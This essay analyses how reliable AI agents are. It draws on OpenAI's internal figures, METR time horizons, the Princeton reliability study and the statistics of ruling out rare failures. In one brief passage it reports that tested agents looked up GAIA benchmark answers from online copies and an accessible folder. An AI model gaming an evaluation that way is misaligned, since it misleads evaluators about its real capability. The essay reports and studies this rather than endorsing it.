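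OpenAI's method of judging success leaves room for error. Its September report used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that decides whether another agent accomplished what the researcher had asked. The report left out tasks whose outcome OpenAI could not establish. Suppose that out of 100 tasks the classifier finds 30 successes, 35 failures and 35 uncertain outcomes. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. OpenAI has since updated its method, so the September and November figures are not strictly comparable.

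The classifier may also miss failures that look like finished work, as many of the failures in Li and colleagues' business tasks did. TechRadar notes that work OpenAI's agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

Human help also makes the results harder to interpret. In the September report, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. The November figures count only what agents did on their own, so they are a better guide to unattended use, but they may understate how useful the agents are to a researcher willing to correct them partway through.

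### Changes in what people delegate

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI warned about this. The rise from 23% to 46% in the share of short research tasks that agents complete on their own may therefore reflect different tasks as well as better agents.

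Suppose that researchers delegated only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The September report shows some movement in this direction, with the use of agents for monitoring and technical help growing notably between January and August. iXBT gives a success rate of 72% for answering technical questions.

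But researchers may also have become more ambitious. OpenAI found that they increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length partly corrects for this, but a three-hour task in October may still have been vaguer or harder than a three-hour task in March. In that case, the agents improved more than the figures show.

Easier tasks probably don't explain the whole increase. In the two-task example, monitoring would have to rise from almost nothing to about 40% of the work to produce a change that large, and success also rose among the longer tasks. OpenAI could find out by giving the March and October agents the same sample of past requests.

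### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the company data to argue that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

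The two success rates OpenAI published for October suggest a similar answer. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, a logistic curve through both points has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. This check is rough because it uses only two points and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than either.

Naam then compares these figures with 80% horizons on METR's scale. He calculates that the METR-scale horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's, which would be about nine hours and six hours. METR did not measure these horizons. Naam extrapolated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. But extrapolation doesn't explain the whole gap. Naam's chart of METR's measurements gives Claude Mythos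 Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, an 80% horizon of four hours, which is 15 times as long as his earlier estimate for OpenAI's models.

A larger problem is that an hour may not mean the same thing in both datasets. METR's times come from people who are new to the task, such as a freelance contractor who has never seen the code. An employee who knows the project may be much faster, by as much as ten times according to estimates Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI's estimates are for an experienced employee, a tenfold correction would reduce his gap from 33 times to about 3, but no correction is needed if they are for a newcomer.

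The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. A researcher at OpenAI may leave out much of what the agent needs to know, or change the goal after seeing the first results. Naam's adjustment is meant to cover some of this, but its size is his judgement. METR found in its original study that agents do worse on messier tasks, so it would expect lower success inside a company even if its measurements were perfect.

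Naam grants that METR's results may be right about METR's tasks, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's daily work. They disagree mainly about what forecasters can infer from the measurements. Naam's comparison gives good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of a job that a company can delegate to an agent. It doesn't establish that the true gap is 33-fold, because Naam did not compare the same tasks, timed and scored in the same way. To test the gap more directly, contractors like METR's could complete a sample of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated, and their times could be compared with OpenAI's estimates.

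## Whether reliability lags behind capability

On tasks of a given length, agents succeed far more often than they did two years ago. A higher success rate doesn't show whether their successes have become more repeatable or their failures easier to predict. To find out, Rabanser and colleagues gave older and newer models the same tests. They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had improved quickly.

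### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to the 26 tasks with verified answers.

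Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It then received five paraphrases of each instruction, with abbreviations and typos that imitated hurried typing. It also had to handle changed data formats and failing tools. After each task, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

The test made 20% of tool calls fail, but the agents probably saw far fewer errors. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error to the agent, and the chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about one failure in ten survives all three retries, so an agent would see an error on about 2% of its tool calls. Most models' scores of close to 1 for handling faults are therefore less impressive.

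The study has twelve metrics, of which eight enter the overall score:

- **Consistency** averages three parts: whether outcomes repeat, whether the agent takes similar steps (itself the average of two metrics), and whether it uses similar resources.
- **Robustness** averages the results for paraphrases, changed formats and tool faults.
- **Predictability** is 1 minus the Brier score, so calibration and discrimination affect the total only through that score.

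Overall reliability is the plain average of these three. With these weights, outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth of the total, so raising an agent's outcome consistency from 0.6 to a perfect 1 would add only about 0.04 to its overall reliability. Rabanser and colleagues report the two safety metrics separately so that a good average can't hide a rare catastrophe.

The final version of the paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, corrects an error in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, the original formula overstated the variation between runs. Whenever the runs of a task disagreed, the score came out negative and the software raised it to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored 0 on that task instead of 0.36. In a post about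 the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues had reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The team also found that agents had been looking up GAIA's answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and that the answers were in a folder the agents could open. It blocked access to both sources before the final tests.

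### Results by property

On GAIA, overall reliability was only loosely related to accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one model that answered 25.7% of the questions correctly and scored 0.82 for reliability, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 76.2% correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 but scored slightly lower for reliability, at 0.84 compared with 0.85. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may run an entirely different web search.

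Outcome consistency was low for many models, especially on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.60. It must have had mixed results on more than 40% of the questions to score that low over five runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely.

Calibration improved, rising on τ-bench from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is perfect. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, also rose on τ-bench, from an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. On GAIA, discrimination fell in several of the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.63. Google's Flash models fell from 0.77 to 0.57, so using confidence ratings to decide which of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to check would work little better than chance.

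The results on sensitivity to wording are better than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-5.2 kept 73% of its GAIA accuracy when the questions were paraphrased, and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. The share kept rose from 77% to 96% between the two Claude Opus models, and from 69% to 88% between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, committed a violation in 64% of runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Progress was not steady, since the rate was about 12% for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 4% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the average severity for Claude 3 Haiku and the two GPT models was between 0.60 and 0.70, on a scale where a medium violation scores 0.5.

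These results have limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues state. The two benchmarks cover a narrow sample of what agents do. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, and another might have given different results. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the violations and may have misjudged some. The choice of metrics was partly subjective, although the team made it before running the experiments so that an expectation of slow progress could not influence it.

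### Comparing two rates of progress

The claim that reliability lags also depends on comparing two scales that aren't equivalent. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on 16.7% of tasks across the two benchmarks but had an overall reliability of 0.69, largely because it handled faults and format changes well and its failures were consistent. A score that starts at 0.69 has less room to rise than one that starts at 0.17.

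In their post, Rabanser and colleagues offer a fairer way to compare. They expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, which means that progress is best measured by how many times smaller the shortfall becomes. (They give this as a reason to distrust a straight-line projection of the preprint's results, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years.)

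This method gives mixed results when applied to the figures on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate on τ-bench roughly halved, from 41% to 19%, as did the shortfall in reliability, from 0.28 to 0.14. On GAIA, the failure rate fell by a factor of 2.6 and the shortfall by a factor of 1.6. In Google's Pro line, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy on both benchmarks. Reliability therefore lags in most of these comparisons, but by less than a chart with both scores on the same axis would suggest.

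### What independence can mean

Rabanser and colleagues describe all four properties as independent of raw capability. This can't be strictly true of consistency, because an agent that succeeds on 99% of its runs fails too rarely for its outcomes to vary much.

The formula for outcome consistency limits how low it can be at a given accuracy. A task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², and because this function is convex, the average over all tasks can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the average success rate. At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0 to 1. At 80% it is at least 0.36, at 90% at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96. The same minimums apply to failure rates, so agents that nearly always fail also have high consistency. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.84, matching the best recent models, because it got most questions wrong every time.

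The predictability score also depends on accuracy. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 79.5% of τ-bench runs and scored 0.844 for predictability. It would have scored 0.837 if it had reported 79.5% confidence on every run.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would be trivially consistent, just as a perfectly accurate classifier would treat every group fairly. But they call the point empty in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

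Accuracy and consistency are independent in the sense that a buyer can't work out one from the other when accuracy is in the middle of the range. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had fairly similar accuracy, at 68.5% and 62.8%, but their outcome consistency was 0.84 and 0.60. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differed even more in consistency, with almost equal success rates.

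The reply is less convincing about the future. Researchers make new benchmarks harder so that the best models fail them, but an airline's refund requests don't get harder when a better model comes out. If agents reach 99.9% on those requests, their inconsistency on a harder benchmark won't matter to the airline.

### Is the gap widening?

One direct way to measure the reliability gap is to count the tasks an agent solves at least once but not every time. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 contain enough data to do this. Their figures appear to come from three runs per task, not the five described in the paper, because the success rates are multiples of 1/78 (26 tasks × 3 runs) and can't be multiples of 1/130 (26 × 5). With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the average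 score determines how many tasks had mixed results.

| | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.80 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency barely changed. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 make an unusually fair comparison on this measure because their success rates, 20.5% and 79.5%, are equally far from 50%, so both models have the same range of possible scores. Their scores differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance.

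However, the last column changed greatly. As far as three runs can show, a customer who needs the agent to succeed every time could have relied on Claude 3 Haiku for at most three of these tasks and could rely on GPT-5.5 for at least 18. That is a very large improvement if reliability means operation without failure, as engineers define it, but a small one under the Princeton definition, which concerns the pattern of failures. Much of the disagreement about whether reliability lags comes from using the same word for both.

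The gap narrowed slightly on these tasks, and theory gives some reason to expect this. An agent that always fails or always succeeds has no gap. If every task had the same success rate p, the share with mixed results over three runs would be 3p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The gap should therefore widen as agents' success rate rises toward 50% and narrow after that.

The GAIA results fit this pattern only partly. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same outcome consistency, with accuracies of 33% and 63%, on either side of the midpoint. As accuracy rose from 47% to 79% across Google's Flash models, consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.84. But Claude Opus 4.5 was far more consistent than GPT-5.5 at a similar accuracy, so something besides accuracy must also affect consistency.

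### Harder work as agents improve

People may feel that agents are as unreliable as ever because they keep giving the agents harder work. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure throughout a task and a 50% time horizon of one hour, meaning that it completes half of its one-hour tasks. If its horizon doubles four times, to 16 hours, it will complete 96% of one-hour tasks but still only half of the 16-hour ones. On METR's flatter curve, with an 80% horizon of four hours like that of Claude Mythos Preview, it would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks. In either case, a user who always delegates jobs as long as the agent's 50% horizon will see half of them fail, however long that horizon becomes.

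OpenAI's internal figures show this kind of improvement at a fixed length, although a change in the mix of tasks may explain some of it.

This argument explains well why AI systems still seem unreliable, but it doesn't refute the Princeton study, which gave every model the same questions. It also doesn't help a company whose work is all long and difficult, since the agent will have a middling success rate there, however well it might do on shorter jobs.

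### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more random

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. It defines "incoherence" as variance's share of the total error. Incoherence is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors are all random.

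Researchers measured how incoherent models' errors were on tasks including science questions, programming and tests of unsafe behaviour. The errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning or taking actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less so. Averaging several attempts reduced the incoherence, as expected with random errors.

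This suggests that people deploying agents will find failures on long tasks harder to anticipate and plan around. It is consistent with the finding by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton that larger models often vary more between runs, which they attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. On a single task with a pass-or-fail score and success rate p, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. A model that improves from 20% to 80% makes a quarter as many mistakes, yet its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. This could explain some of the results for larger models, but it is a poor explanation of the results for longer reasoning, because models tend to reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them, where p is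 low.

### Marcus and Witkin

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the alarm that followed METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours. He argued that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that nobody had data for 95% or 99% success. He also expected current methods to work best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer.

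Both points have held up fairly well. METR still doesn't publish 99% horizons, and its November 2026 update found models weak at work that required judgement. But METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, so short horizons at high success rates are not evidence of slow progress.

Marcus also predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. Such a score would reflect capability more than reliability, because it measures how many jobs an agent can do, not whether the agent would succeed at the same job again.

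Nathan Witkin argues in *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay in Arachne, that agents are unreliable now and will probably stay that way. He supports the first claim with the Princeton study and ten recent benchmarks, noting that no model comes close to 90% on those benchmarks.

Most of his figures are average success rates, which measure capability. They are good evidence that agents aren't ready to do this work unattended, but not that reliability lags behind capability. Two of the benchmarks also report repeated success, and their results differ considerably. On τ-bench Banking, a customer support test, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% of single runs and solved about 21% of tasks four times in a row. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%. Its main problem on this test was that it couldn't do most of the tasks.

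On TaxBench, GPT-5.5 Pro had a pass@1 of about 78% and a pass^5 of about 29%, but the drop may not be evidence of severe inconsistency. TaxBench may have calculated pass^5 by raising the average success rate to the fifth power (0.78⁵ is about 29%) instead of counting the questions the model answered correctly in all five attempts. A pass^5 of 29% is the lowest possible at a 78% success rate, and the model would reach it only if it had the same chance of success on every question.

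Witkin's forecast rests partly on how scores changed within each family of models. Scores on τ-bench Banking and on FACTS, a test of factual accuracy, rose more slowly than scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. This comparison has the same problem with scales as the Princeton one, and τ-bench Banking is part of the index.

He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly in mathematics and programming, and that most office work lacks clear criteria for success. This is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't apply to all office work. Li and colleagues, for example, improved a model by training it on business tasks that a program could check.

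Results from later in 2026 support Witkin's description of the present better than his forecast. No model in Li and colleagues' tests came close to 90% either. Yet Google's models had become much less likely to guess when they didn't know an answer, and OpenAI's agents had doubled their success on short research tasks in seven months. After the Trump administration suspended access to Claude Fable 5, Witkin had also suggested that government restrictions might keep newer models from most businesses, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was publicly available by December.

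## How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

If an airline tries its refund agent on 1,000 requests and sees no failures, it knows that failures are uncommon. It doesn't know whether they are rare enough for the agent to handle ten million requests a year with nobody checking. Since at least the early 1990s, computer scientists have argued that no practical amount of testing can justify some uses of complex software. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

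1. Some uses require an extremely low failure rate, because a single failure would do enormous harm.
2. A test without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.
3. Bringing that limit down to the required rate would take more testing than anyone can do.
4. Testing alone therefore can't justify those uses.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has just seen n successes in a row can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became too unlikely to believe. The usual cut-off is 5%:

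(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To rule out a given failure rate, a tester therefore needs to run enough trials that about three failures would be expected at that rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
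|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion |

To show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a tester needs 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years.

One failure during the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure, while one that is ten times better has a 74% chance.

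Heavy use makes rare failures matter more. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use will happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses, but a tester who runs 100,000 trials has a 90% chance of never seeing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

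### Aircraft software and driverless cars

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

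They also asked whether debugging records could replace some of this testing. Programmers can plot how the failure rate falls as they fix each bug, then extend the trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

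Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

They also calculated what a perfect record is worth. The formula for a constant failure rate, e^(−λt), requires a known λ. An observer who doesn't know λ has to average over all the rates that are still plausible after a failure-free period t₀. For an observer with no other knowledge of the program, the result is

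probability of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. An observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure to give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research institute RAND, applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. It starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

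That calculation assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the developer would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

### Where testing is practical

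The third premise holds for flight software but not for many other uses. A company that can tolerate one failure in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini themselves gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

Butler and Finelli noted an exception for slow systems that a tester can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and handles ten a second during testing, the test takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. They dismissed this case because flight computers receive inputs many times a second. But a refund agent resembles it, since a tester can run thousands of copies at once. Li and colleagues ran more than 180,000 trials to test 18 models on business tasks.

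Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that developers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Ashmore therefore expected that safety standards would not require it, and that developers who only followed a standard could miss chances to reduce risk. The industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that this recommendation is strongest for SIL 4, the strictest safety level, although the standard recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

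### What counts as a trial

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. If a model had succeeded in all 10,140 of its runs in Li and colleagues' test, the rule would put its failure rate below about 1 in 3,400. That limit holds if failures are pure chance, as they are for agent A. But the test ran each of 507 tasks 20 times. If success depends entirely on the task, as it does for agent B, the repeats add no information and the limit is only 1 in 169. Most real agents fall somewhere between the two.

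To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester may need close to 30,000 different tasks, which are much harder to produce than 30,000 repeat runs. The tasks also need accurate scoring. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, a flawless agent will appear to fail about 300 times, and someone will have to investigate each case. If the scoring program misses half of all real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tasks with no recorded failures is 6/n instead of 3/n.

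The limit also applies only to the mix of requests and the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no upper limit on how much worse the new one might be. A programmer who changes three lines can examine what depends on them, but retraining a language model may change millions of weights at once, so the developer has less reason to assume that behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. A strict tester would start from zero with every release, while a more lenient one would count some of the old evidence, though there is no agreed way to decide how much.

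### Copies that fail together

Engineers often protect against hardware failures by installing three units and using the majority output. If each unit fails once in a million times, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Software engineers hoped to get the same benefit by having separate teams each write a version of the same program.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

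Copies of one AI model have more in common than those programs did, because they share every weight. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests, and a company runs three copies and takes the majority answer. If the copies fail at random, two or more will fail on the same request only 0.03% of the time. But if the model always fails on the same 1% of requests, all three copies will be wrong together, so voting won't help. Using models from different developers should help, but developers train on much of the same text, so their models may also share some weaknesses.

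Shared failures also affect how much damage can happen at once. An insurer can budget for rare losses like agent H's only if the firms it covers have them at different times. If an update to a popular database program triggers the same mistake in every copy of the agent, thousands of firms could lose their records in one afternoon. The insurer could then go bankrupt even if the expected loss per request were unchanged.

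The rule of three doesn't account for failures that occur only under untested conditions. A tester who runs 30,000 requests on one day, with one version of the database program, has tested the system under only one set of conditions.

A check that works differently from the model offers better protection. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design critical systems with validation in mind, using few interacting components and keeping their interactions simple. The $200 limit on an agent's refunds fits this advice, because the program that enforces it is short enough for a programmer to verify by reading it. The airline then doesn't need to prove that the model will never attempt a $50,000 refund. Such a limit doesn't help with decisions that no simple rule can check, such as whether a customer's complaint is justified.

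### Waymo's record on the road

If testing before release can't provide enough evidence, use after release might. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

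| | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. A count of three could come from a true average as high as nine, but even an average of nine would be a reduction of about 85%.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that is the minimum for a fleet with no deaths. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record of zero would be only borderline evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. With one death, the company would need about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface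 streets.

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. It also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulations of past crashes can't reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

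Outside researchers have confirmed the general result with earlier data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate of these police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. It warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

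Critics also question the comparison with the average human driver, who may be distracted or driving an old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's advantage mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo partly answers this by citing a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that overall safety figures can be used as public relations and to play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

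The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a statistical comparison. Recent miles make up most of the total because the service has grown, but the figures can't rule out that the latest release is somewhat worse than the one before it.

Waymo had to put its cars on public roads before it had this evidence, because it could collect the evidence only there. Kalra and Paddock had recommended pilot programmes for this reason. Waymo instead bases each release on a "safety case", which sets out criteria for the system and the evidence that it meets them, and later uses the crash record to check that process. It also expanded gradually, from Phoenix in 2020 to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

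Gradual release works for cars because a single crash harms a limited number of people and investigators can learn from it. It is a poor way to find out whether an AI agent would ever shut down a national power grid, because even one such failure would be unacceptable. Gradual release also depends on someone counting how often the system is used and noticing each failure. An agent's failures are harder to notice than injury crashes because the agent often appears to have completed the task.

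### Adding earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes an observer who knows nothing about the program in advance. A developer usually knows something, such as how earlier products performed, and a Bayesian calculation can include it. But an optimistic starting belief may then determine the result. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must already believe that before testing begins.

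Conservative Bayesian methods limit this danger. The engineer states only what the earlier evidence supports, and the calculation then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. Suppose an engineer has good grounds to be 90% sure that an agent fails no more than once in a million tasks, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails no more than once in 10,000. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly one in a million with probability 0.9, and just above one in 10,000 with probability 0.1. After n successes in a row, the engineer's confidence in the target is

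0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

The engineer's confidence reaches 95% after about 7,500 trials, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If the engineer is only 50% sure at the start, reaching 95% takes about 30,000 trials, so the earlier evidence removes almost none of the testing.

The reduction in testing time is too small to make testing practical for the most demanding uses. If the engineer is 90% sure that an aircraft system is a hundred times better than required, the test still takes about 86,000 years, down from about 340,000.

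The 90% also needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who knows nothing else should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. A developer would need eight successes in a row to reach 90%. Each of those eight earlier products would need about 3 million failure-free uses to show that it met the one-in-a-million standard. A popular AI product passes 3 million uses quickly, but its developer would have to check them reliably enough to know that none had failed.

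The earlier products must also be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Similarity would be especially hard to measure for a new model that differs from its predecessor in size, training data and tools.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was acceptable. But a model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate this by running the query many times or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

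Two queries that both produced harmless answers may therefore have very different probabilities of producing a harmful one, such as one in a billion and one in a thousand. Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with high probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries it should take to see a score that high. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of queries.

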